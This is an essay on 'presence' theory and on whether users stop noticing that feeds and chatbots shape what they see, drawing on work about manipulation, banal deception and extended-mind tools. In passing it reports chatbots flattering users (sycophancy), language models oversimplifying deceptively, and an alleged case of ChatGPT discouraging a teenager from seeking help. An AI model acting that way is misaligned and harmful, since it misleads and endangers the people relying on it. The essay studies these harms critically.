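# Measuring When Users Stop Noticing That an AI Shapes What They See

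## What it means to stop noticing an AI

People who scroll a recommendation feed or ask a chatbot questions usually know that software picks or writes what they see, but they can lose awareness of this while scrolling or chatting. Communication scholars and psychologists call this lapse *presence* and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in people watching television, meeting by video or wearing virtual-reality headsets, and more recently in people talking to chatbots. It remains unclear how to tell that a user has stopped noticing the software, and whether it matters.

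### One user and two systems

A woman might quarrel with her sister, spend half an hour in the evening watching short videos on Instagram, and then ask a chatbot whether the quarrel was her fault.

Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, a public description last updated in November 2025, describes four steps in choosing the videos she sees. The software gathers all the videos that might interest her, some from accounts she follows and some that resemble what she has been watching. It looks at signals such as a video's length, and a lightweight model keeps about 100 candidates. Further models predict what she would do with each one. The software then turns the predictions into a relevance score for each video and plays the highest-scoring ones first. TikTok gives a similar account of its For You feed, with an extra check that replaces a video if it is too similar to the ones around it,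 for example because they use the same sound. If the woman lingers on a video about cutting off difficult relatives, she may well get more of them. Her screen doesn't show her the videos that were passed over. When Meta announced a set of these descriptions in 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted a company executive calling the user's interaction with the ranking "invisible to the naked eye".

The chatbot is in a different position because it writes the answer itself. ProMarket has described this change in shopping advice. Shoppers used to find reviews through a search engine, endorsements from influencers and rankings on a marketplace, and they could at least in principle decide how much each source was worth. A chatbot gives them one answer, having already combined the sources, framed the choice and ordered the options. Its answer about the sister also mixes general advice on apologies, a guess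 at her motives and some reassurance, all in the same tone, so the woman can't easily tell what each part is based on.

Her question is ordinary. David Deming, a Harvard economist who co-wrote OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, told Marketplace (2025) that the biggest use is personally tailored advice and instruction. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations and found that roughly 6% came from people who wanted a view on what to do next in their lives.

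Both systems are examples of *mediation*, in which technology stands between a person and what the person perceives by selecting, wording or generating it. The person also influences the system. The feed learns from how long the woman watches. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) describes software that a language model reconfigures as someone works with it. Even pauses and deletions count as signals, and the user adapts to each change in turn. The paper concludes that such a computer is better thought of as a medium than as a tool.

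### The illusion of non-mediation

"Presence" is short for "telepresence", a word that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, used in 1980 for equipment that lets an operator see and feel what is happening in a distant place. The word spread to virtual reality and then to ordinary media, picking up new meanings. Lombard and Ditton (1997), two communication researchers, found six in the literature, including the warmth a medium can convey, its realism, and the sense of having gone somewhere else. They combined all six by defining presence as "the perceptual illusion of nonmediation". According to *Presence and Television* (Lombard, Reich and colleagues, 2000), this requires that the person does not register the medium and reacts as they would have without it. The reaction is much easier to observe than the lack of awareness. A viewer who flinches at a ball flying toward the camera has reacted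 as though there were no screen, but may still have been aware of it.

*The Concept of Presence* (2000), a statement by the International Society for Presence Research, came out of an email discussion among presence scholars that spring. *Presence Theory*, an encyclopedia entry by Lombard, Lee and colleagues, still built on it in 2017. The statement starts from the point that all experience passes through the senses, which some scholars call "first order" mediation. Technology can add a second layer by generating or filtering what a person experiences. Presence occurs when the person's perception partly or wholly fails to register the role of that second layer. The statement uses "technology" broadly, to include novels and paintings as well as television and computers.

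On this account, presence is a property of the person and varies between people using the same device. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* reports that the researchers who introduced the idea of social presence in 1976 instead thought of it as a "quality of the medium itself", with some media better than others at carrying facial expressions and tones of voice.

The statement also sorts presence into types. In *spatial presence*, users feel as if they are in another place. Other types concern how lifelike the sights and sounds are, how believable the events are, and how absorbed the user becomes. The type most relevant to chatbots is *social presence*, the sense of being with or talking to another being through or in a medium. In one form of it, called *medium as social actor*, no other person is involved and the user responds to the technology itself as if it were a person. In the statement's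 example, a computer fills the role of a bank teller or teacher, and even experienced users may follow social norms toward it, perhaps without being aware that they do.

Some researchers think this definition is far too broad. In *The Core of Presence*, Waterworth and Waterworth wanted to reserve the word "presence" for the perceptual illusion of being in an external environment. A reader of *Moby-Dick* who claims to smell the sea is speaking metaphorically, and healthy people almost never confuse a novel with their surroundings. They argued that if every kind of absorption counts, presence becomes just another name for conscious attention. Under their definition, a text chatbot would produce no presence, however gripping the conversation.

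They have a point about the feeling of "being there". But whether a person notices technology's role in an experience is a separate question, and we can sensibly ask it about a page of text. Only the wide definition fits feeds and chatbots. However, it makes absorption hard to distinguish from not noticing the technology, and this problem carries over to presence questionnaires.

### Knowing and noticing

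According to the International Society for Presence Research, people in a state of presence can correctly report that they are using technology, except in extreme cases. Their perceptions overlook this fact only "at some level and to some degree".

A user *knows* that an AI is involved if they can say so when asked, and *notices* it if they have it in mind during use. The woman on Instagram would probably pass any quiz on whether software ranks her videos. But a quiz can't measure whether she still has the ranking in mind by the fortieth video, because the question would remind her of it.

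The statement offers some possible explanations for how a person can know something and still fail to notice it, but acknowledges that the right one is unknown. Perception may run automatically, without evaluating the role of the technology. Or two streams of processing may run side by side, so that a virtual-reality user is aware of the headset in one stream and shrinks from a sharp object in the other. People may also turn their attention away from reminders of the technology, as when patients use virtual reality to treat a phobia. Some users therefore want to stop noticing, and benefit when they do.

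Presence comes in degrees. A viewer who sees a television as a box showing pictures has none. A virtual-reality user who is thinking about the equipment but still feels inside the scene has some, and a person in a flight simulator who briefly seems to be really flying has the most. In one attempt to measure such differences, Lombard and colleagues showed 65 students ten short clips filmed from the point of view of someone moving fast, on either a 12-inch or a 46-inch television. Both groups reported a sense of physical movement, but students with the large screen felt it more strongly, thought the movement was faster, and showed more arousal in recordings of the electrical activity of their skin. The experiment is decent evidence that reactions grow by degrees, but much weaker evidence that noticing fades by degrees, because students could react this way without forgetting the television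 and a big picture might be more exciting for other reasons.

Presence also changes from one instant to the next. As of 2000, nobody had established whether each instant has its own degree of presence, or whether presence switches on and off, perhaps within milliseconds, and only feels continuous. The difference complicates measurement, because a user who half-notices the ranking for ten minutes could easily give the same answer afterwards as one who notices it fully for five minutes and forgets it completely for the other five.

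A *break in presence* is a moment when an outside event or a passing thought brings the technology back to the user's attention. On a feed, the cause might be a video so badly chosen that the woman wonders why she got it. In a chat, it might be an error message or a reply that contradicts the one before. A notice reminding her that she is talking to an AI is meant to cause a break.

### Two lapses under one word

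A chatbot user can lose sight of the fact that a machine is answering, or of the fact that a system chose or worded the information. The word "presence" covers both, but either can happen without the other. The woman may treat the chatbot as a gadget, feel no companionship, and still take its account of her sister as a plain description of what happened. Someone else may be fond of a chatbot and double-check everything it tells him. With a ranked feed, forgetting the machine rarely comes up, because viewers may get attached to the people in the videos but don't think of the ranking as a friend.

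*Speaking to No One* (2026), a theoretical paper on chatbots and delusion, argues that most users treat the system as a tool and tacitly acknowledge its limits, while for some it becomes a "quasi-interlocutor". That may well be right about most users, though the paper does not count them. But the claim only covers whether people see the chatbot as a someone. A person who uses a chatbot as casually as a calculator could be the one who never thinks about how it worded the answer.

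Presence theory has mostly studied how users stop noticing the machine. Lombard and colleagues' encyclopedia entry reviews more than a dozen theoretical frameworks. Roughly half explain where users feel they are, and the rest explain whom or what users feel they are with, or how they identify with an avatar or a virtual body. None addresses users forgetting that somebody or something selected the material, and the types of presence in the 2000 statement don't cover this either. Recent work on AI has kept the same focus. *Relational intelligence in AI chatbots*, for instance, treats social presence as a matter of warmth, empathy and human-like cues, and hypothesizes that it strengthens the link between trusting a chatbot and engaging with it.

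The definition applies to feeds, because the statement's first sentence covers experience that is "filtered through" technology, and ranking 100 videos is filtering. The gap is in the research, since evidence that people treat a warm chatbot like a person shows very little about whether they forget that a feed is ranked, or that a summary could have come out differently.

### Existence, operation, direction, effect

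"Not noticing the AI" is still too vague to test, because a user can fail to notice several things about an AI. It helps to separate four of them. This working division was made for feeds and chatbots and does not come from the presence literature.

| What goes unnoticed | On the feed | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Existence:** that an AI is involved | The woman thinks she is seeing the newest videos from accounts she follows | She gets a reply from a shop's help desk and assumes an employee typed it |
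| **Operation:** that it is shaping this item now | She knows about the ranking, but it doesn't cross her mind when the next video starts | She knows it is a chatbot, but reads its summary of what therapists advise as if she were reading the therapists |
| **Direction:** which way it leans | She doesn't realize that the ranking favors whatever she is likely to keep watching | She doesn't realize that the answers tend to take her side |
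| **Effect:** that it has changed her view or choice | After a month of such videos she thinks breaking with family is more normal than she used to, and puts this down to experience | She goes to bed surer that she was right, and credits her own reflection |

Users can easily miss that an AI is operating on a feed, partly because they don't give it instructions. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that TikTok's feed starts by drawing inferences from implicit signals, such as how long someone watches a video. In controlled experiments on the app, they found that the most effective explicit way to get rid of unwanted content was to mark a video "Not Interested", an option that TikTok buries in the interface. A more visible button would help users remove unwanted content and also remind them that there is a system they can instruct.

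The direction in which a system leans is harder to see, and it need not be political. TikTok describes its system as impartial toward the content it recommends, but a system can be impartial between opinions and still strongly favor whatever holds attention. Meta's list of predictions for Instagram gives a fair idea of this lean. It includes whether a user will leave within three seconds, comment, reshare, follow the author, or watch for longer than 95% of the people who watched videos of the same length. One prediction is whether the user would click "Interested" if asked, but none of those listed is about whether the video is accurate.

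The best-known bias in chatbots is a tendency to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, discusses a study in *Science* in which chatbots from around mid-2025 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did on average. In several of the study's experiments, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, half with a sycophantic chatbot and half with a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the other. Tappin objects to the word "harmful" because whether a chatbot harms someone depends on what would have happened otherwise.

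The user faces the same difficulty. She can notice the AI's existence and operation by paying attention or reading a label, but she needs a comparison to notice its direction and effect. She would need to know what a less agreeable chatbot would have answered to see that this one leans her way, and what she would have thought without it to see that it changed her mind. She can't learn either from a single conversation, however closely she reads it. She could therefore be fully aware that an AI is writing to her and still miss its direction and effect, which seem most likely to matter.

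### Three views of whether it matters

A few more terms come up in arguments about the lapse. *Trust calibration* is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is, so relying too little is as much a failure of calibration as relying too much. *Hidden influence* affects a person's decision without their knowing it. A *disclosure* tells users that an AI is involved. A *warning* also tells them how the AI may mislead them.

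There are three main views on whether unnoticed technology is a problem. One is that when nobody notices an AI, its ordinary influence becomes hidden influence, which some philosophers count as manipulation. Another is that a good tool should disappear from attention, and that demanding constant awareness of it would ruin it. Defenders of this view can add that the disappearance isn't specific to AI, since *Concerning invisibility of media* attributes the invisibility of computers to human psychology rather than to the technology. The third is that noticing an AI may make little difference. People respond socially to computers they know are machines, so perhaps they also trust and follow an AI about as much when they have it in mind as when they don't.

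These views differ on questions of fact as well as value. The factual questions are whether people who stop noticing an AI trust it more than it deserves, whether influence works better when it goes unnoticed, and whether telling people about the AI changes what they believe or do. To answer them, researchers first need to find out what users know about their feeds and whether noticing can be measured.

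## The case that unnoticed AI makes influence hidden

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) makes the fullest argument that it is dangerous for users to stop noticing a technology. It argues that to manipulate people is to influence them in a hidden way, that people stop noticing technology they are used to, and that such technology is therefore an ideal means of manipulating them. The paper discusses targeted advertising, ride-hailing apps and election campaigns, but its reasoning also applies to feeds and chatbots.

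### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser and colleagues contrast manipulation with persuasion and coercion, which are more open. A manager who wants her sales staff to work late can persuade them by pointing out that summer shoppers stay out longer or by offering overtime pay, or she can coerce them by threatening their jobs. Either way, the staff know what she is doing and decide accordingly. A manipulator interferes with the decision itself, so that people act on someone else's reasons and believe those reasons are their own.

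They illustrate this with two stories about a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of her until she gives in. In the second, friends who know she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides to stay sober. On their account, only the second group manipulated her, even though it did her good. She knew the first group was tempting her, so she could weigh that fact and put up defenses. The harm is to her autonomy, her ability to act for reasons she recognizes and endorses as her own. This harm can occur even when the outcome is good, or is the same one she would have reached alone.

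This argument faces a difficulty, because nobody sees everything that influences them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked what a government would have to disclose for its influence not to count as hidden, and whether it must explain the psychology of disgust next to the graphic warning on a cigarette packet. Susser and colleagues reply that reliable assumptions are enough, and smokers can guess roughly why the warning is there and how it works. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden, because the usual guess would be wrong.

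An influence is hidden if people are not conscious of it, or if it defeats the assumptions by which they would normally become conscious of it. The influencer must also intend to hide it, since accidents and nature shape everyone's choices without making anyone feel controlled. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) add that the target couldn't easily have become aware of the influence by trying to understand it. This last condition later creates a problem for the argument about technology.

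### Technology that drops out of view

Susser and colleagues compare digital platforms to eyeglasses. People pick up a magnifying glass and point it at something, but they wear glasses and forget them until the lenses get dirty or break. Similarly, they argue, people attend to the pictures and directions on a phone but hardly ever to the phone itself, and even experts spend little time thinking about what the software is doing. The idea comes from the philosophy of tools, which usually treats receding from attention as a strength, but Susser and colleagues see it as a risk. "A determined manipulator could not dream up a better infrastructure," they write. If manipulation depends on people being unaware, a technology they don't notice makes it easier.

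Digital platforms also collect the information a manipulator would need. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers as young as 14 felt "worthless" or "insecure", so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook denied offering such targeting. Susser and colleagues say that the targeting, if it happened, was undoubtedly manipulative, because few of the teenagers would have known why they were seeing that advertisement just then.

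Susser, in *Invisible Influence*, adds that the setting in which people make a choice can now change to suit each person. Behavioral economists had shown that diners tend to take whatever food a cafeteria puts at eye level. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each person who walked in, as websites and apps already do. He calls such settings *adaptive choice architectures*. One of his examples is the fitness app Garmin Connect, which responds to a day of fewer steps than usual with a list of ten healthy work habits, one of which is an advertisement for a $40 sleep program.

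This makes the case stronger than the eyeglasses do. Diners at an ordinary cafeteria can see that everyone faces the same counter, but the woman watching Instagram after the quarrel with her sister sees a selection that nobody else gets. When she turns to the chatbot, it writes an answer for her alone, using what she has just told it about her feelings. She is thinking about her sister, and she has nobody else's selection or answer to compare with her own.

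### Deception that users welcome

In 2018 Google played a recording of its Duplex software phoning a hair salon to make an appointment, in a synthetic voice that paused and hesitated. The employee apparently took it for a person. Critics argued over whether this was deceitful and whether Google had faked the demonstration. In *Deceitful Media*, Natale (2021) thinks a subtler kind of deception matters more, one that continues even when nobody mistakes the machine for a human.

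He calls it *banal deception*. Designers build it into products using what they know about psychology, such as people's readiness to hear a personality in a voice. It is an ordinary part of daily life and useful, because an assistant that people can chat to is easier to fit into a home. It leaves gaps for the imagination to fill, so a voice without a face can seem more personal than a robot. Users don't think of it as deception, although they half cooperate with it. They wish a voice assistant goodnight knowing that it doesn't sleep, much as filmgoers enjoy an illusion they could see through if they tried. *Social Chatbots and Character* (Bell, 2026) quotes the literary scholar Marco Bernini, who describes chatbot users as people who "simultaneously know and partially forget" that they are the only human present.

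Natale accepts a definition of deception that includes cinema, though this may seem too broad to be useful, and wants to judge each deception by its results. He gives the example of a companion robot whose cute design makes its owner fond of it. This looks harmless until the manufacturer starts using the owner's affection to influence her politics. She is just as fond of the robot as before, and no more or less aware that it is a machine, but her fondness now serves a different purpose.

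Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, extends the idea from talking machines to media in general, and argues that ranking algorithms and AI have made banal deception far more common. He and Iliana Depounti have also written about *artificial sociality*, technology that simulates social behavior and emotional connection without having either. According to Loughborough University's *The 'illusion' of social AI*, a 2025 summary of that work, their examples include Replika, a companion chatbot, Spotify's AI disc jockey, and ChatGPT's use of "I". They argue that companies deliberately cultivate the illusion to keep people using the product. They also describe users having to renegotiate the relationship whenever a chatbot's personality changes, which is probably one of the few times the company behind a companion becomes obvious.

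Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, apply the idea to chatbots. Research on deceptive design has mostly dealt with tricks that an investigator can photograph, such as a hidden opt-out button, and chatbots have few of these. Anyone who can type and hold a conversation can use a chatbot, and they suggest that this ease of use makes the deception invisible. They cite a study in which the most common deceptive behavior by language models was oversimplifying, at about 54%. Oversimplified answers can mislead even users who remember that a machine wrote them.

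Their main example is a lawsuit against OpenAI over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his main companion, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from seeking help elsewhere. Narwane and colleagues call such harms banal because the chatbot is designed to be agreeable and helpful, not to do damage. These are only allegations, and a user could come to depend on a chatbot while fully aware that it is an AI. The paper proposes adding friction to conversations, teaching users about banal deception, and auditing long interactions instead of single screenshots. It is a position paper and does not test these proposals.

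### What the view predicts

If people miss a technology's influence when they stop noticing the technology, a feed or chatbot should sway them more when they aren't thinking about it. They should also trust it more than its reliability warrants, since nothing prompts them to ask where an answer came from. Anything that reminds them of the AI should make them harder to sway.

These predictions rest on a psychological claim, that people who become aware of an influence take it into account and can defend themselves. They don't follow from the definition of manipulation alone, which allows for hidden influence that changes nothing. Susser and colleagues support the psychological claim with stories like the one about martinis, not with experiments. They also concede that nobody knows how well Cambridge Analytica, the firm that built personality profiles of voters from Facebook data, influenced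 anyone. In *Measuring Automated Influence*, Susser and Grimaldi argue for bringing ethical criticism and empirical research on such influence closer together, which this question needs. Experiments on covert persuasion can test the first prediction directly.

One of Susser's proposed remedies rests on the third prediction. He wants designers to sometimes give up some smoothness so that users can see how a system is influencing them. He doesn't think this would be enough, so he also wants companies to be required to reveal what their systems are for and how they work, and to have a strict duty to serve users' interests.

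### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the starting point, because he thinks people can manipulate each other quite openly. He offers five cases, three of them from other philosophers:

- A father who considers New York dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until guilt makes her cancel the trip.
- An office worker openly drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic, hoping that a relapse will cost this rival a promotion.
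- Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promise good treatment to African American soldiers who defect. The soldiers know it is a trick, but the offer spreads distrust through the ranks and the army withdraws their units.
- Zaire, an expert in online targeting, starts seeing advertisements for baby products as she nears 30. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, yet begins to doubt whether she should stay childless.
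- Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favors posts that stir up emotion, and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still comes away angrier at the media and the left.

Susser and colleagues had already considered guilt trips and the rival with the drink. They say that a target who can't resist is being coerced, and that one who can has merely acted on bad reasons. This account is tidy but strained, because a father's pleading is not much like a threat at gunpoint, and calling the daughter's reasons bad leaves out what he did to her. Klenk is probably right about how people use the word "manipulation".

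A better reply is to drop the word "manipulation" and argue that hidden influence can be objectionable in its own way, even if some manipulation is open. The daughter can tell her father to stop, but the woman reading about calories can't say anything to her friends because she doesn't know they are involved.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride isn't manipulating him once the buyer sees through it. Whether manipulation occurred would then depend on the buyer's alertness instead of the salesman's conduct. Victims could be at fault for failing to spot it, and governments would have an excuse to educate the public instead of regulating companies. Susser and colleagues have a good answer. They define *manipulative practices* as strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate, and propose to judge them by whether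 the influencer tried to conceal the effort and exploit a weakness. The salesman's ploy is therefore a manipulative practice even when it fails.

Klenk holds that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons there may be for it. He originally called this carelessness, but switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because people kept picturing someone lazy. A feed that favors whatever holds attention fits this description fairly well, if the software or its makers can have aims in the relevant sense. It would fit whether or not the woman had the ranking in mind, so labeling the feed would not change that. The choice of definition could also matter in law, since the European Union bans certain manipulative techniques in AI.

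The examples of Zaire and Marianne also cast doubt on the predictions, whatever one calls their treatment. Both are thinking about the technology and know which way it leans, yet it still influences them. The examples are invented, so they show only that awareness could fail to protect people, not how often it does.

### What has to be hidden

The examples in *Online Manipulation* suggest that an AI's direction, rather than its existence, operation or effect, has to go unnoticed for its influence to be hidden. Uber's drivers know that the company makes the app and wants them on the road. Susser and colleagues don't think the app clearly manipulates drivers by lining up the next passenger before a ride ends, because drivers can see what it is doing. They do object to the app's heat maps, which mix predicted demand with actual demand and so mislead drivers about where they can make money. Drivers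 see the map but don't notice that it favors Uber's interest in having cars spread around the city.

The bribed cigarette warnings work the same way, since every smoker sees them and only their purpose is secret. Whether people notice the effect matters less. The woman who read about calories knows that the articles put her off drinking, but her friends still manipulated her. Knowing that an AI exists matters mainly because people who don't know about it can't ask which way it leans. So influence counts as hidden chiefly when people don't notice its direction, including whose ends it serves.

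The argument from habit doesn't establish that the influence is hidden. It explains why the woman stops thinking about the ranking by the fortieth video and so fails to notice its operation. But she could recall the ranking in a second if she tried, so its influence isn't hidden by the test in the companion paper. The comparison with glasses is also misleading about the direction of influence. Glasses draw attention when they stop doing what the wearer wants, whereas a chatbot that takes her side against her sister is giving her what she wants, so nothing draws her attention to the direction of its influence. To establish that this direction is hidden, the argument needs Susser's other points, such as that choices are personalized and companies keep their purposes to themselves.

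The strict definition of manipulation also requires intent. A chatbot may flatter its users because people preferred flattering answers during training, without anybody planning it, and under that definition this is not manipulation. Other researchers have dropped the requirement. Zinke-Wehlmann's review of 28 studies, *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, describes a framework by Carroll and colleagues in which a system can manipulate because its training rewards engagement, or because it imitates manipulative text. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) likewise counts humanlike design as deception, intended or not, once it extends to claims of agency and selfhood. Loosening the requirement seems right for a company that has measured such a tendency and left it in place, but "manipulation" is a stretch for one that doesn't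 know about the tendency, even though its users are no better able to see it.

Habit may still contribute something. The woman might know, if asked, that chatbots tend to agree with people, yet not think of it while reading that her sister was unreasonable, because she has stopped noticing that an AI is shaping what she reads. A well-timed reminder could then bring it to mind. This claim is narrower than the one about an ideal infrastructure for manipulators, and it can apply only to users who already know which way the system leans.

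## The case that good tools should go unnoticed

Many designers and philosophers think it is good when people stop noticing a tool. They reason that people use a tool to do something else, so a tool that keeps drawing attention to itself is badly made or broken. The idea started with hand tools, and later writers extended it to computers and the mind.

### From hammers to computers

The usual starting point is Heidegger's *Being and Time*, from 1927. A carpenter who is hammering well thinks about the work and not the hammer. Heidegger called a thing used in this way *ready-to-hand*, and a thing that someone merely looks at, as an object with a certain weight and shape, *present-at-hand*. He thought people understood a hammer better by using it than by staring at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Martin Heidegger* quote his remark that skilled handling "is not blind;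 it has its own kind of sight". The carpenter can aim and adjust her grip without thinking about either.

In Heidegger's account, a carpenter notices her hammer when something is unusable, missing or in the way. If the head works loose, the hammer isn't on the bench, or a pile of timber blocks the bench, she has to stop and deal with it. Psychologists have since tested this in the laboratory with a malfunctioning computer mouse. The account suggests that people can safely ignore a good tool because they will notice when it stops being good. Much of the argument about feeds and chatbots depends on whether this is true of software.

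Weiser applied the idea to computing in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991). His team at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto was building networked displays ranging from sticky note to blackboard size, and wanted to put hundreds of them in a room. He expected people to notice them no more than they notice the writing on a candy wrapper or the 22 electric motors in a typical car. A driver paying close attention might be able to tell when each motor started, "but there would be no point to it." He argued that people can think past things to new goals only when those things disappear in this way. In *The World is Not a Desktop*, Weiser (1993) wrote that "a good tool is an invisible tool."

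By that standard a chatbot is a poor tool. Weiser objected to any computer that he would have to talk to or have a relationship with, because it would take up too much attention. He also mocked people who wish their computer would show them only what interests them. He called this a wish for magic, which he associated with psychology and salesmanship and considered a dangerous model for design. Yet in 1991 he had described, without misgivings, a prototype noticeboard that recognized people by their badges and changed its notices to suit them, much as a personalized feed does.

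Weiser's main worry about hidden computers was that bosses, officials and marketing firms could use them to spy on people, and he hoped encryption would prevent this. But encryption only keeps outsiders from reading what the noticeboard has recorded about someone. The noticeboard's owner can still choose notices for their own benefit.

Weiser later softened his position. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, he and Brown wanted technology to move easily between the edge of a person's attention and the center. Drivers don't listen to the engine, but they notice an unusual noise at once, which shows that they were keeping track of it. Weiser and Brown thought that people take control of a thing by bringing it back to the center. They admired the "Dangling String", an eight-foot length of plastic that an artist hung from a motor in an office ceiling and wired to the computer network. It whirled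 when the network was busy and twitched when it was quiet, so people could sense the traffic without reading a screen. Calm technology is a more defensible ideal than invisibility, because people can ignore it and still find out when something has changed.

### The notebook as part of the mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers went further and argued that some tools are part of their users' thinking. One of their examples was the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to count only the mental turn as thinking.

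Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, because he uses the notebook as she uses her memory. They pick out four features that make this plausible:

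1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses whatever he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

They consider the first three crucial. They are less sure of the fourth, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs that they never consciously accepted.

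Automatic endorsement worries people who see unnoticed technology as a means of manipulation. If somebody changed the address in the notebook, Otto would walk to the wrong street without doubting it. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether he would believe the altered entry. They point out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too, and suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If they are right about Otto, whoever alters his notebook is altering his mind, which is a reason to guard the notebook more closely.

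Otto has some protection when he trusts an entry without thinking about it, because he thought about it when he wrote it down. The woman asking a chatbot about her sister has no such protection, since the chatbot composes its answer on the spot. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That may well describe many chatbot users today. They would meet the first three conditions but fail the one that requires having checked the information earlier.

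Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, place generative AI between work that a person intends and directs from within and a process that extends beyond the person. They call the result "midtended". *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) stresses that such mixtures are ordinary and holds that humans naturally build thinking systems that include outside resources. This is probably true, but being natural doesn't make a habit any harder to exploit.

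Automatically endorsing information is also different from failing to notice its source. Otto automatically trusts what he reads in his notebook, but he can see that it comes from the notebook. Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, deny that a tool has to go unnoticed to count as part of the mind, though other philosophers still hold that it does. A chatbot user could likewise believe everything they read while staying aware that an AI wrote it, or forget about the AI and still doubt a claim that sounds wrong.

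### What checking costs

The main argument for letting tools go unnoticed is that attention is scarce. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart observe that users don't want to keep checking equipment that works, because checking gets in the way of using it. A writer struggling with unfamiliar software may never finish the thought she was trying to write down.

Sometimes people can't attend to a tool and use it at the same time. In work by Paul Bach-y-Rita, blind people wore a camera connected to a grid of vibrators on their skin. With practice, they stopped feeling the vibrations and perceived objects at a distance instead. Some could feel the vibrations again if they tried, but while they did, they stopped perceiving the objects.

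Roughly, a check is worth making if the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the effort it takes. That average is the chance that the tool is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check would reveal the error, multiplied by the damage the error would do. If a tool is almost never wrong, or its errors hardly matter, checking it every time is a waste of effort.

This is a good argument for ignoring a tool already known to be reliable, but it doesn't help people identify which tools are reliable. People have to learn that from experience or occasional checks, and they need some way to find out if a tool gets worse. Experiments on reliance can test whether people actually save their checking for unreliable systems.

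### When a tool should reappear

The philosopher Michael Wheeler accepts much of this but thinks AI changes what designers should aim for. His *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* distinguishes machines that operate without a user, such as self-driving cars, from those people use directly, such as many phone apps. He had already argued in 2019 that designers should sometimes resist the urge to make AI tools disappear.

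His reason was that AI can classify the world differently from the people who use it. In one experiment, researchers altered pictures of cars so slightly that people could see no difference, but a network trained to recognize cars classified them as something else. Wheeler imagined a headset that classifies situations for its wearer and displays the results in front of her eyes. She would catch some of the strange results, but others might gradually change how she classified people without her noticing. If the headset had become part of her mind, its classifications would be among her own unconscious beliefs, and people might judge her for acting on them.

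Wheeler illustrated his solution by contrasting ordinary music with Muzak, the company that piped specially flattened recordings into workplaces to keep productivity steady. One of its executives said people were meant to hear the music but not listen to it. Wheeler wanted some smart technology to be more like ordinary music, which draws attention even when nothing has gone wrong. Road signs and a map app's spoken directions already do this, since drivers notice them and can question them while continuing to drive. He didn't want people to argue constantly with their machines, and he was content for simpler devices to go unnoticed.

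This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if users have something to compare the AI's output with. A driver told to turn left can see whether there is a road there, but unless she knows the town, she can't tell whether the route is the quickest or a detour past a shop that paid for it. Wheeler's argument doesn't depend on bad motives, since a network may simply classify things oddly, but a company with its own goals gives users another reason to pay attention.

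### Seeing through and seeing into

People often mean opposite things by "transparency" in AI. Designers in Weiser's tradition call a tool transparent when users see through it, like a clean window. Campaigners for transparent algorithms want people to be able to see into them. Andrada and colleagues call these *transparency-in-use* and *reflective transparency*. For them, reflective transparency includes seeing how a system changes its users, since someone who relies on satellite navigation may not realize what it has done to their sense of direction.

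A system can go unnoticed in use without letting users examine how it works. Andrada and colleagues describe Facebook's ranking as practically invisible to users, although they can barely see how it works and have very little power to customize it. A system can also do both at different times. A map app should go unnoticed while a driver is on the road, but it can let her examine and change how it chooses routes while she is planning the trip. Andrada and colleagues recommend that AI systems in constant use do some of both.

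A carpenter has little need to examine how a hammer works, because it has no settings, its maker no longer influences how she uses it, and she notices immediately if it bends nails.

A spelling checker is more complicated, because somebody else decided which words it accepts. It underlines doubtful words and the writer decides whether to change them, so it draws her attention roughly where it is needed. It can miss an error, such as "form" for "from", but she can find that by rereading. It may also favor American spelling, but she can look up the alternatives in a dictionary, and the company that made the checker gains little from her choice. She can therefore ignore the checker most of the time with little harm.

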